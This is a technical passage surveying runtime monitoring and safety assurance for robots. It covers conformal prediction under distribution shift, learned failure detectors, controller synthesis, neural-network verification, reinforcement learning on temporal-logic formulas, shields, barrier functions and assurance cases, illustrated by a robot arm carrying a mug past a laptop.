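The average can also be high even when the bound often fails in a difficult scene. Suppose the laptop is in its usual place in 90% of runs and right beside the tray in the other 10%. If the bound always holds when the laptop is in its usual place but only half the time when it is beside the tray, the average is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. The guarantee still holds on average, but someone who sees the laptop beside the tray should not rely on it.

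A similar problem affects the certified runs. The proof of Lindemann and colleagues' theorem bounds the rate of overoptimistic errors among all runs. However, the theorem states that the formula holds with a probability of at least 1 - δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C. With δ = 0.05, that wording suggests that at least 95% of certified runs will satisfy the formula. But if the monitor certifies only 10 runs out of 100 and the bound fails in 5, all 5 failures could be among the 10 certified runs.

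The guarantee also applies to only one forecast per run. If the monitor makes new forecasts at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a 5% failure rate, the probability that at least one bound fails may be as high as 20%. At 30 forecasts a second, the sum of the rates exceeds 100% within a second and no longer guarantees anything. To cover every time step, the engineer has to record the largest error over all forecasts in each calibration run and rank those errors instead. The episode-wide guarantee of Hoxha and colleagues has this stronger form.

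As with calibrated image predicates, the guarantee is relative to the recorded data. If the calibration runs contain estimates from a camera, perception errors need a separate calibration.

### When the new runs differ from the old ones

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from a different source than the calibration runs. An engineer may have collected those runs in a simulator, or on a table where nobody moved the laptop. Such a distribution shift can make large errors more common than the ranking implies.

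*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the guarantee by assuming a limit ε on the size of the shift. It measures the shift using f-divergences, a family of distance measures. The simplest is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If this distance is at most 0.02, an event that occurs in 97% of calibration runs occurs in at least 95% of new runs.

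The correction for total variation follows directly. To hold in a share 1 - δ of new runs, the bound has to hold in a share 1 - δ + ε of runs like the old ones. The rank becomes

p = (K + 1)(1 - δ + ε), rounded up

For δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Assumed shift ε | Rank with 99 calibration runs | Fewest runs that give a bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97th | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99th | 99 |
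| 0.05 | none | no number is enough |

At ε = δ, the bound would have to hold in 100% of runs like the old ones, and no finite amount of calibration data can establish that. If somebody rearranges the table in one delivery out of twenty, the new scenes alone can amount to a shift of 0.05. The errors in those scenes can be arbitrarily large, and the old runs contain no information about them.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the correction with an artificial F-16 example. They took one simulated flight and added random noise to the altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated a shift of 0.142 and allowed a failure rate of 20%. With 2,000 calibration runs, the correction raises the rank from 1,601 to 1,885. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test runs each, the direct method reached the intended coverage of 80% only with the correction. Versions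 of the indirect method reached it even without the correction because they are more cautious.

In a more realistic simulation, a Franka robot arm picks up a small box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. Near the inspector, the box must not exceed a speed limit. In the calibration runs, the box started at a random position in a 20 cm by 20 cm square. For the test runs, Zhao and colleagues moved the square by 1 cm along both axes. They again aimed for 80% coverage, with 1,500 calibration runs and 50 repetitions of 200 test runs. The direct method used a shift of 0.051, and the indirect variants used 0.076. The indirect variants achieved coverage above 80%. For the direct method, Zhao and colleagues plot the distribution of coverage over the 50 repetitions but don't state an average.

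The Franka experiment also shows how little shift the method can tolerate. The two squares share 19 × 19 cm, or 361 of 400 square centimetres, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 39/400, almost 0.1. By that measure, moving the box by 1 cm would void a guarantee with δ = 0.05. Zhao and colleagues measured the shift on the forecast errors, where it is smaller, but at 0.051 it still exceeds 0.05. Total variation measures how much probability has moved rather than how far the box has moved, so it can exceed δ even for a 1 cm shift that hardly matters to a robot arm.

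The experiment has two further limits. Zhao and colleagues excluded all runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so the coverage figures don't apply to dropped boxes. They also estimated ε from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but an engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly and would not need a correction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate serves only to validate the method and that ε works as a tuning parameter in practice. In follow-up work on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise write that ε is often not known exactly beforehand. In that case, the corrected guarantee depends on the value chosen for ε.

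The 2023 paper's more lasting contribution may be a better indirect method. It divides each step's error by a typical error for that step and calibrates only the largest of these ratios in each run. One ranking then covers the whole forecast, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the future steps, and 19 runs are again enough for δ = 0.05 if there is no shift. The older method would also have required ε below δ/H for a forecast over H steps. With δ = 0.2 and 13 steps, that limit is 0.015, far less than the ε of 0.076 in the Franka experiment.

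Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the bound during operation. The bound grows after forecasts that were too optimistic and shrinks after a series of successful ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares it with the robust method for monitors that predict collisions up to five steps ahead. The adaptive method can handle any shift, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. It also needs failed forecasts to correct itself, which is acceptable if a failure means that a mug comes slightly too close, but not if it means a collision with a person.

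### Monitors that change the runs they predict

A monitor that only records its forecasts does not change the robot's behaviour. But if a monitor's alarm makes the arm slow down or swerve, the arm produces runs that did not occur during calibration. The monitor itself then causes a distribution shift, even if the robot's surroundings have not changed.

Interventions also remove the evidence needed to measure the shift. If the arm swerves at t = 1, nobody can observe how close the mug would otherwise have come to the laptop, so the engineer can't tell whether the alarm was false and has no forecast error to add to the calibration data.

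Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this problem for controllers that use conformal bounds, and their methods also apply to monitors that intervene. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) considers a controller that changes from one episode to the next. A bound calibrated under one version is valid only for that version. The paper assumes that, from any starting position, switching versions can raise the error score by at most a known amount, and it adds an allowance for this increase to the old bound. For example, if slowing down near the laptop can add at most 0.5 cm to the mug's forecast error, a 2 cm bound becomes 2.5 cm. The 0.5 cm limit is hard to prove because it has to hold for practically every starting position.

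People make the problem harder because they react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the result an endogenous distribution shift. Suppose an engineer calibrates an arm that makes no allowance for errors in its forecasts, and finds a bound of 2 cm on those errors. The arm then keeps 2 cm more distance from people's hands. People notice and reach across the table more boldly, so the errors grow and a new calibration gives 3 cm. The arm keeps more distance again, and people's behaviour may change again. The paper looks for a bound that stays the same when an arm already using it is recalibrated.

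*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes the more convenient assumption that a new controller may change which states are visited, but not the distribution of forecast errors in any given state. The method divides the states into regions and computes a separate robust bound for each. This approach would suit an arm that now passes the laptop at a greater distance, but not the people in the previous example, whose behaviour changes even when the arm is in the same place as before.

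The most direct remedy is to test the complete system with its interventions switched on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller with a safety filter that can take over. If k of N new runs enter a forbidden state, the paper describes the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N - k, k + 1) distribution. With 100 runs and no failures, 95% of that distribution lies above 0.97. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about how the filter changes the runs. However, it describes only the system's overall success rate, so it can't be used to predict a violation during a particular run, and the tests have to be repeated whenever an engineer changes the filter.

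### Failure detectors without a formula

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. On real robots, they typically succeed 30 to 60% of the time with instructions they were not trained on, so there are many failures to predict. Writing a separate formula for every possible instruction would be impractical.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that takes the numbers the policy network computes internally just before choosing an action and uses a small additional network to turn them into a failure score. It uses no formula and no forecast of the robot's path. The researchers trained the additional network on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run was labeled only as a success or a failure, with no record of when anything went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision.

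The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over the run. The threshold is computed from successful runs alone, using a form of conformal prediction. This guarantees that at most a chosen share α of new successful runs of the same kind will trigger an alarm at any point from start to finish, but it does not bound the rate of missed failures. By contrast, Lindemann and colleagues' bound limits overoptimistic forecasts and does not limit false alarms.

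The main measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50. "Unseen" tasks were not in the detector's training data. The third method checks whether the network's internal numbers are closer to those from stored successes or stored failures.

| Method | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
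|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that scores each step and adds up the scores | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| Small recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Comparison with stored runs | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

In simulation, the detector generalises fairly well to new tasks. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs per task, the best score on unseen tasks was only 64.2, and it varied by about 6 points depending on which tasks were held out. One version of the detector did slightly worse than the simple baseline on these unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that failures in the real tasks were too varied to share a recognisable pattern.

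The guarantee on false alarms also weakened on unseen tasks, which are a distribution shift from the seen tasks the researchers used to calibrate the threshold. The share of successful runs without an alarm stayed close to the guaranteed 1 - α on two of the five benchmarks but fell below it on the other three.

In one simulated benchmark, with α set to 0.15, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after only one time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting scene rather than an error in progress. Such an early flag is still a good reason to ask for help.

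Many alarms came before the time at which people reviewing the videos thought somebody should have intervened. But the reviewers marked a failure only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed several grasps, and in runs that failed only because time ran out, they marked the end of the run. An alarm that came before the reviewers' mark may therefore still have come after the robot's mistake.

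The two kinds of monitor have never faced the same test, so the published results allow only a rough comparison:

| | Formula with conformal forecast (Lindemann and colleagues) | Learned detector (*SAFE*) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At most 2 of 100 simulated driving runs violated a requirement after certification | Failed run scores higher than successful run in 78% of pairs in simulation and 64% on a real robot (unseen tasks) |
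| Lead time | Set by the forecast, up to 2 seconds for the F-16 | Varies, sometimes from the first step |
| False alarms | No guaranteed limit | At most α for familiar tasks, more on some unseen ones |

Neither paper states in its text what share of failures its monitor detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. *SAFE* shows this as curves, and Lindemann and colleagues report coverage instead. To choose between the two monitors, an engineer would need that figure for both, measured on the same robot and the same runs.

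The two methods also detect different things. A monitor for (b) can forecast that the mug will come within 5 cm of the laptop, but it does not check for a loose grip. A learned detector may detect the loose grip even if no one wrote a formula for it. However, it is trained on labels that record whether the robot completed the task. If an arm pours coffee over the keyboard and delivers the empty mug, a reviewer who checks only the tray would label the run a success, and the detector would learn to treat similar runs as normal. Training also requires failed runs. The researchers collected 30 for each real task, which is reasonable when failure means that a ball misses a bowl, but not when it could injure someone.

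## What can be guaranteed about a learned or partly modelled robot

A warning that the mug is about to come too close to the laptop does not keep it away. An engineer who wants to promise that the arm will obey its formula can support the promise in four ways, each of which needs different knowledge:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build the controller from the formula | Every run of the model satisfies the formula | A model of the robot, correct sensors and true assumptions about the surroundings |
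| Prove the formula for a trained network | Every run from the stated starting positions satisfies it | Equations of motion and a network small enough to analyse |
| Train the controller on the formula | A success rate in tests | Many trials, and tests that resemble the later use |
| Enforce the formula during the run | No run breaks a safety requirement | A cautious model, enough warning time and a safe fallback |

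### Building the controller from the formula

Synthesis constructs a controller automatically from a formula. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) divides the robot's workspace into convex cells. True-or-false propositions represent which cell the robot occupies, which of its actions are switched on and what its sensors detect. An algorithm then builds an automaton that reads the sensors at each step and selects the next cell and actions, while ready-made motion controllers drive the robot between cells. Such a robot can search several rooms for an object and return to its base after finding it, so its route depends on where the object is.

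If no controller can guarantee the task, the algorithm produces none. Suppose a person sitting at the table may put an arm across the mug's path. No controller can guarantee delivery, because the person might block the path forever. The engineer can add the assumption G F *free*, which means that the path becomes free again and again. The algorithm can now produce an arm that waits and then crosses. The complete formula has the form "assumptions → requirements", so it is vacuously true when the assumptions fail:

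| Person | Robot arm | Assumption | Requirements | Complete formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away | Delivers the mug | true | true | true |
| Moves away | Drops the mug | true | false | false |
| Blocks the path forever | Waits forever | false | false | true |
| Blocks the path forever | Drops the mug on the laptop | false | false | true |

As Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge, nothing is guaranteed once the surroundings break an assumption.

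A controller can also break an assumption itself. Suppose the engineer assumes that the laptop never moves, but in the model, pushing the laptop moves it. An arm that pushes the laptop makes the assumption false and so satisfies the complete formula, whatever it does with the mug. The engineer can prevent this by assuming nothing about things the robot can influence. Some later synthesis algorithms also look for controllers that cooperate with their surroundings where possible.

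Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore use a fragment called GR(1), which needs much less computation. GR(1) excludes F G *inside*, "the mug eventually gets into the tray and stays there". An engineer can write G F *inside* together with G(*inside* → X *inside*) instead, but this is stricter, because once the mug is in the tray, the arm may not take it out, even to set it down better.

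The guarantee also requires perfect sensors, a fully known workspace and, in their model, a robot that can change direction instantly. In 2013, Medina Ayala, Andersson and Belta removed the requirement for a known workspace in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*. Their robot starts with no map beyond its current cell and adds each new cell it sees. If no route through the known area satisfies the formula, the robot considers paths to the edge of that area. A monitor rejects every path that would already violate the formula and computes how far each remaining path is from satisfying it. The robot then chooses a path by weighing that measure against the travel distance.

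The method is described as sound and complete, assuming exact motion, accurate sensors and perfect knowledge of the robot's position. Even under these assumptions, the robot can fail where someone with a full map would succeed. Suppose the robot may cross a freshly cleaned strip of floor only once, there are two crossings, and the goal is behind one of them. If the robot picks the wrong crossing, it cannot come back without breaking the rule, and without the map no planner can determine beforehand which one is right.

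### When an assumption fails unnoticed

In the discrete model of the table, the arm crosses a free path in one step. The real arm may need two seconds, and the person may keep clearing the path for only half a second at a time. G F *free* is then true, but the arm never gets across.

*Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explicit assumptions, which appear in the planning model, from implicit ones, which connect the model to the real world. In its example, a drone photographs an area cell by cell to find a missing person. The planning model explicitly assumes that the drone takes each photograph before it leaves the cell. The plan also relies on an implicit assumption that each photograph covers the whole cell, which is false if the drone tilts too far. The drone then completes its plan,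 the person appears in none of the pictures, and the searchers may wrongly conclude that nobody is there. The paper calls this a silent mission failure, because the drone missed the goal, a false assumption made the formula true anyway, and the user cannot tell that the mission failed.

Monitors checked the assumptions in real flights of a small drone over 116 cells, each 4 by 4 metres. During each photograph, the drone had to be within 1 metre of its target position, above 8 metres, and tilted by less than 3 degrees. The monitors recorded violations for analysis after the flight, so that searchers would know which parts of the result were inconclusive. At the flight height of 8.5 metres, a tilt of 3 degrees moves the centre of a picture by about 45 cm. Formulas about assumptions need validation, as formulas about tasks do. For example, the simplified rule in the article sets only an upper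 limit on each signed angle, so it would accept a tilt of 20 degrees in the negative direction, which moves the centre of the picture by 3 metres, out of the cell.

A monitor can also help during a flight. One explicit assumption is that every command to fly to a location eventually leads to arrival. No finite trace can refute this, so Zudaire and colleagues had a monitor predict how far a simulated fixed-wing aircraft would miss its next location. They gradually increased the wind while the aircraft patrolled three locations. When the predicted miss rose above 100 metres, the aircraft computed new routes until it found one that would reach the location. Later the wind became too strong, and the monitor sent the aircraft back to its launch point.

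In another simulation, the monitor's predictions became inputs to the synthesised plan. The aircraft had to try again after a near miss, skip the location after a predicted failure, and abort the mission after an abnormal drift. The plan therefore included a response to strong wind, which the original assumption had ruled out. The new guarantee is weaker because it covers either arrival or a warning, and it depends on the warning being correct. The predictions come from a simplified two-dimensional model of the aircraft. The published flights show that the approach works in these scenarios, but not how often the monitor misses a broken assumption.

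### Proving a formula for a neural controller

An engineer can try to prove that an existing trained controller obeys the formula. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the robot can reach from given starting states while the network controls it. If no state in this set violates the requirement, no run from those starting states does. The analysis must account for the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the robot's position and the new position becomes the network's next input.

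Suppose a network has learned to move the mug towards the laptop by (d - 6)/2 cm each second, where d is the current distance. The mug then never comes closer than 6 cm. A simple analysis starts with all distances from 18 to 20 cm, for which the network chooses movements of 6 to 7 cm. It subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance and the smallest movement from the largest distance:

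| Step | Distances the mug can really have (cm) | Computed bounds (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 20 | 18 to 20 |
| 1 | 12 to 13 | 11 to 14 |
| 2 | 9 to 9.5 | 7 to 11.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 to 7.75 | 4.25 to 11 |

At step 3 the lower bound falls below 5 cm, so the proof of (b) fails although the controller is safe. The bounds are too wide because the analysis does not account for the larger movements occurring at the larger distances. Better tools track this connection or divide the starting set into smaller pieces. Analysing ten pieces takes little computation with one variable, but dividing each of 12 variables into ten pieces would give a trillion combinations.

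This growth is why published proofs concern fairly small systems. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, includes a quadrotor with 12 state variables among its larger benchmarks for neural controllers. The benchmark supplies the equations of motion, and the network receives the state instead of camera images. A vision-language-action policy takes whole images and has billions of parameters, so it is far larger than the systems these proofs cover.

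Cameras also make verification harder because nobody has an equation that gives the image for every possible scene. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to produce runway images for different positions and headings, then analysed both networks together. The proof covers only the images that the second network can produce, so if it never produces a certain kind of shadow, the result does not apply to a real runway with that shadow.

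Where a proof is impractical, engineers often use falsification, which searches for a run that violates the formula. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification finds faults but gives no guarantee when it finds none. A reachability proof is stronger, but it applies only to one set of network weights, so engineers have to repeat it after every retraining.

### Training on the formula

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. A formula's robustness, which seems a natural reward, depends on the past as well as the current state. At t = 4, two arms may hold the mug in the same position after one passed the laptop at 6 cm and the other at 4 cm. The first can still satisfy requirement (b), but the second has already violated it. Standard algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards,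 so they need some form of memory to use this reward.

An automaton can provide this memory if the policy receives the automaton's state along with the sensor readings. The training program can then reward the policy whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, which is one that counts towards satisfying the formula.

Bozkurt and colleagues use such rewards to maximise the probability of satisfying an STL formula. Maximising average robustness instead could lead to a worse policy. For example, one policy might always have a robustness of 1 cm, while another has 10 cm in half its runs and -4 cm in the rest. The second has the higher average, 3 cm, but violates the formula half the time.

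They prove that a policy whose expected total reward is exactly 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. According to their proof, a total of 1 requires the automaton to be in an accepting state at every step. A task such as F *inside* starts in a waiting state, which is not accepting. In the reward scheme they adopt, with a step reward of 0.1, each waiting step multiplies the total by 0.99. A perfect delivery that waits from t = 0 to t = 3 therefore has a total reward of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and the theorem does not apply to it. Even for formulas where a total of 1 is possible, a finite number of tests cannot establish that the expected value is exactly 1.

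Robustness by itself also gives little guidance during a long task. For a requirement such as "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, have software propose a time for each visit, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B. A policy network then learns to meet this schedule, with rewards for approaching the next goal and for completing it. After training, a second network, the critic, estimates which schedule is most likely to succeed. On a simple simulated system in which a point moves in a plane, the choice of reward made a large difference:

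| Reward | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalties for broken constraints | 46.9% |
| Robustness, penalties and distance to the next goal | 84.6% |
| All terms, including progress towards the goals | 89.0% |

In the main comparison, the method succeeded in 87.5% of runs on this system, 86.5% on a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot. Most competing methods stayed below 10% on the last two systems, even though each could count the best of ten attempts per starting state. Meng and colleagues do not guarantee that training finds the best policy. They also exclude "or" and requirements of the form "always eventually".

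The additional rewards can also have gaps. When a goal is to stay in a region for some time, the published rule records success if the robot is there at the beginning and end of the period. A mug that bounces out of the tray and returns before the period ends would still earn the progress reward, although the distance reward and the final robustness score discourage this.

Most training methods learn a single formula, so a new task requires new training. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, tested five methods that accept an LTL formula as an input and should also work with formulas they have not seen before. The tasks take place on a grid of letters, among coloured zones on a floor, and around coloured regions within reach of a simulated robot arm. Each entry gives the success rate for formulas of the kind used in training, followed by the rate for new ones:

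| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepLTL | 83% / 70% | 84% / 71% | 98% / 95% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 79% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 66% | 85% / 63% | 90% / 82% |
| LTL2Action | 59% / 1% | 58% / 4% | 37% / 0% |

GenZ-LTL, an earlier method from the same group, trains its policy on one intermediate goal at a time. A new formula therefore mostly recombines familiar goals, which plausibly explains GenZ-LTL's small losses. Of the three methods tested on endless tasks, it is also the only one that models safety constraints explicitly.

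The arm's perfect score covers only reaching and avoiding regions, because the benchmark leaves out grasping and placing. Each figure comes from 500 trials, 100 for each of five training runs. Even with 500 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

The benchmark also includes tasks that never end, such as visiting several places infinitely often while avoiding others. No test can show that a robot succeeds at such a task, so Guo and colleagues count how often the robot breaks a safety constraint and how often it passes through accepting states. On letter-grid tasks that require visiting several letters infinitely often, GCRL-LTL broke a constraint in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%.

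### Why more trials may not be enough

Suppose the gripper drops the mug once in 10,000 steps on average, independently of what happened before. The probability of no drop is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, over 1,000 steps and 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, over 100,000 steps. On an endless run, the gripper drops the mug with probability 1. A gripper that never drops the mug would also pass a 1,000-step test, so passing usually does not show whether the probability of success on an endless run is 1 or 0.

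Learning fails for the same reason. Suppose the robot can choose between two grips, one that never fails and one that fails on average once in 10,000 steps, but nobody knows which is which. After 1,000 trial steps with each grip, there is about a 90% chance that the robot has seen no failure. In that case its data are the same whichever grip is the bad one, and it can only guess. A longer test would help with this pair, but for any number of trials fixed in advance, there is a failure probability small enough to cause the same problem.

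*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses an argument of this kind to show that even simple safety requirements without a time limit cannot be learned with finite-sample guarantees. A finite-sample guarantee gives a number of trials, based on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, after which the learned policy is probably close to the best one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) shows that such guarantees are possible for exactly those LTL formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps.

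Very rare failures matter little when a task has a fixed number of steps. If the task lasts 1,000 steps, a grip that fails on average once in ten million steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, so mistakenly choosing it over a grip that never fails lowers the chance of success by only about 0.01 percentage points. G *clear* is therefore learnable in principle for a five-second delivery but not for a robot that works forever.

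The result means that good test performance does not extend to an unlimited future without a further assumption. For example, if an engineer knows that any grip that can fail does so at least once in 10,000 steps on average, about 30,000 steps without a drop are enough to rule out a bad grip with 95% confidence. The trials themselves cannot establish this minimum failure rate. Training can still produce good policies, as the success rates of GenZ-LTL show.

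### Shields that block actions

Enforcement leaves the learned policy unchanged and puts a second program, a shield, between the policy and the motors. The shield allows an action if the robot can still obey the safety requirement afterwards, and otherwise replaces the action.

Suppose the arm moves towards the laptop by a whole number of centimetres every tenth of a second, and this number can change by at most 1 each time. If the arm has just moved 3 cm, it must move at least 2 cm and then 1 cm before it can stop, so it travels at least another 3 cm. If only 2 cm remain before the 5 cm limit, the arm has not yet violated (b), but it can no longer avoid doing so.

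To find such states, software first marks every state that violates the requirement. It then marks every state in which the surroundings can force the arm into a marked state whatever the arm does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. With 3 cm left and a speed of 2, the shield would block accelerating to 3, since the arm would then have no room to stop. It would let the policy keep its speed, which leaves 1 cm, or slow down.

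A similar filter can work on plans from a language model. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) developed RoboGuard for robots whose users may give malicious instructions. A separate language model, which does not receive those instructions, turns general safety rules and a map of the surroundings into LTL constraints. A synthesis program then changes the proposed plan as little as possible so that it satisfies them. In tests with malicious instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

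If the synthesis step works correctly, every remaining plan satisfies the constraints. The robot can then act dangerously only if the constraints or the map are wrong, or if it departs from the plan. For example, "never carry an open container over electronics" protects a laptop only if the map contains the laptop and identifies it as electronics.

### Barrier functions

Barrier functions apply the same idea to continuous motion. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in the allowed region, such as the margin of *clear*. The controller then has to choose movements that satisfy

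dh/dt ≥ -αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, the mug may lose margin at up to 7 cm per second when it has 7 cm left, but only at 1 cm per second when it has 1 cm left. The margin then never falls below its starting value times e^(-αt), so it cannot become negative. If the policy's command would reduce the margin faster than this, the filter substitutes the permitted movement closest to that command.

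The constant α determines how often the filter intervenes. In the mug trace, the margin falls from 7 cm at t = 1 to 2 cm at t = 2. With α = 1, the margin at t = 2 would have to be at least 7/e, or 2.6 cm, so the filter would have slowed the arm even though the run satisfied every requirement. With α = 2, the lower limit would be 0.9 cm, which permits this part of the run but allows the arm to approach the laptop faster.

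The proof assumes that the arm can always carry out the permitted movement. A heavy arm cannot change its speed instantly, so a function based only on distance is not enough. If the arm approaches at speed v and can brake at deceleration a, the engineer can subtract the braking distance v²/(2a) from the margin. For a learned policy on a complex robot, finding a suitable function can be the hardest part, because every state with h ≥ 0 must leave at least one permitted movement.

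### One switch to a fallback controller

In another arrangement, the learned policy controls the arm until a monitor hands control to a simpler fallback controller. Suppose the mug approaches the laptop at 10 cm per second, the monitor receives a reading every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to act, and the fallback brakes at 10 cm/s². The camera may overestimate the distance by 2 cm. The monitor then has to intervene at any reading of 14 cm or less:

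| Event | Measured distance (cm) |
|---|---|
| A reading just above 14 cm triggers no alarm | 14 |
| The next reading triggers the alarm | 13 |
| The fallback begins to brake | 12 |
| The arm stands still | 7 |

The true distance at the end is at least 5 cm, so (b) holds. The intervention starts while the mug is far from the limit, because the monitor has to check whether the fallback could still succeed after one more reading.

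The calculation assumes a conservative model. If somebody pushes the laptop towards the mug at 5 cm/s during the last 1.2 seconds, the laptop moves 6 cm, and the mug ends up over the keyboard or against the screen. If the coffee makes the arm brake at only 5 cm/s², the braking distance doubles to 10 cm and (b) fails as well. Covering both cases requires a larger distance, which causes more unnecessary stops.

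It also depends on enough warning. If the camera first detects the laptop at 9 cm, no fallback with these brakes can meet the requirement. Slowing down where visibility is poor helps, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

Finally, the arm needs a safe state it can retreat to. Standing still 5 cm from a laptop is safe as long as nobody moves the laptop. But if the fallback intervenes on every attempt, the arm never delivers the mug, so the robot also needs a rule for when the policy may take control again. The rule should require a larger distance from the laptop than the one that triggered the fallback. Otherwise control could switch back and forth with every reading.

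Stopping is not always safe. Suppose the arm is holding a mug of hot coffee over a person's lap when the monitor detects a fault in the policy. If the arm stops, the mug stays above the person and may slip from a loose grip. If the gripper opens, the coffee falls. Moving the arm away quickly may spill the coffee, and the slow route back may pass over the person's legs. Similarly, pulling over was the wrong fallback for Cruise's driverless taxi after its collision because the pedestrian was underneath it.

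Switching at that moment is too late, because no available fallback is clearly safe. The monitor should have intervened before the mug entered the space above a person. That requires a rule in the specification that forbids this space and a sensor that detects people.

The person can also lean under the mug. Suppose the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react and the arm then needs 1.2 seconds to move a full mug out of the way without spilling. Someone moving at 1 metre per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. At a table where people sit half a metre from the arm, no monitor can give that much warning. The engineer would have to change the task, for example by fitting a tight lid, letting the coffee cool first or choosing a route that stays out of people's reach.

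## From a satisfied specification to a claim of safety

If a monitor has reported "satisfied" after every delivery, its verdicts cover only the deliveries so far. Whether the laptop's owner should let the arm keep working at the desk also depends on later deliveries and on harms that the formulas may not cover. The owner needs an argument that connects the verdicts to that decision, and engineers in safety-critical industries write such arguments down.

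### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system in a stated use. When the claim is about safety, it is also called a safety case. The claim must be specific, such as "On this desk, with one laptop and only adults present, the arm damages the laptop in at most one delivery in 1,000," because "The arm is safe" is too vague to argue for.

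Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds a case from a few kinds of parts, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists. In the mug task they could be:

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States a property of the system | The arm stops before the mug is within 5 cm of the laptop |
| Evidence | Establishes a fact related to a claim | Measurements of the braking distance with a full mug |
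| Argument | Connects evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim | If the alarm comes early enough and the brakes work, the mug stops in time |
| Side claim | Adds an assumption or justification that the argument needs | Nobody pushes the laptop towards the arm |
| Defeater | Records a doubt about any of the other parts | The engineer tested the brakes with an empty mug |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the mug hitting the laptop. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the labels used to test the monitor came from the monitor's own camera, agreement between the monitor and the labels is poor evidence that either is right.

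According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in a case should depend on how many potential defeaters the engineers have examined and resolved, and on how serious those defeaters were. This is hard to quantify. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to write "6|8" when engineers have resolved six of eight known defeaters. If a careful reviewer then thinks of two more, the score drops to 6|10, although the arm has not changed and the engineers now know more about it. A team can also easily get a perfect score by looking for few defeaters.

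### Five premises between the verdict and the claim

The inference from "the monitor reports satisfied" to "the robot is acceptably safe" needs at least five premises:

1. **Right formula:** every run that satisfies the formula is acceptably safe.
2. **True predicates:** the predicates that the monitor evaluates have the same truth values in the world.
3. **Adequate model or representative data:** later runs stay within the model behind the proofs, or resemble the runs behind the statistics.
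4. **Timely alarm:** when a violation is approaching, the monitor raises its alarm early enough for a response.
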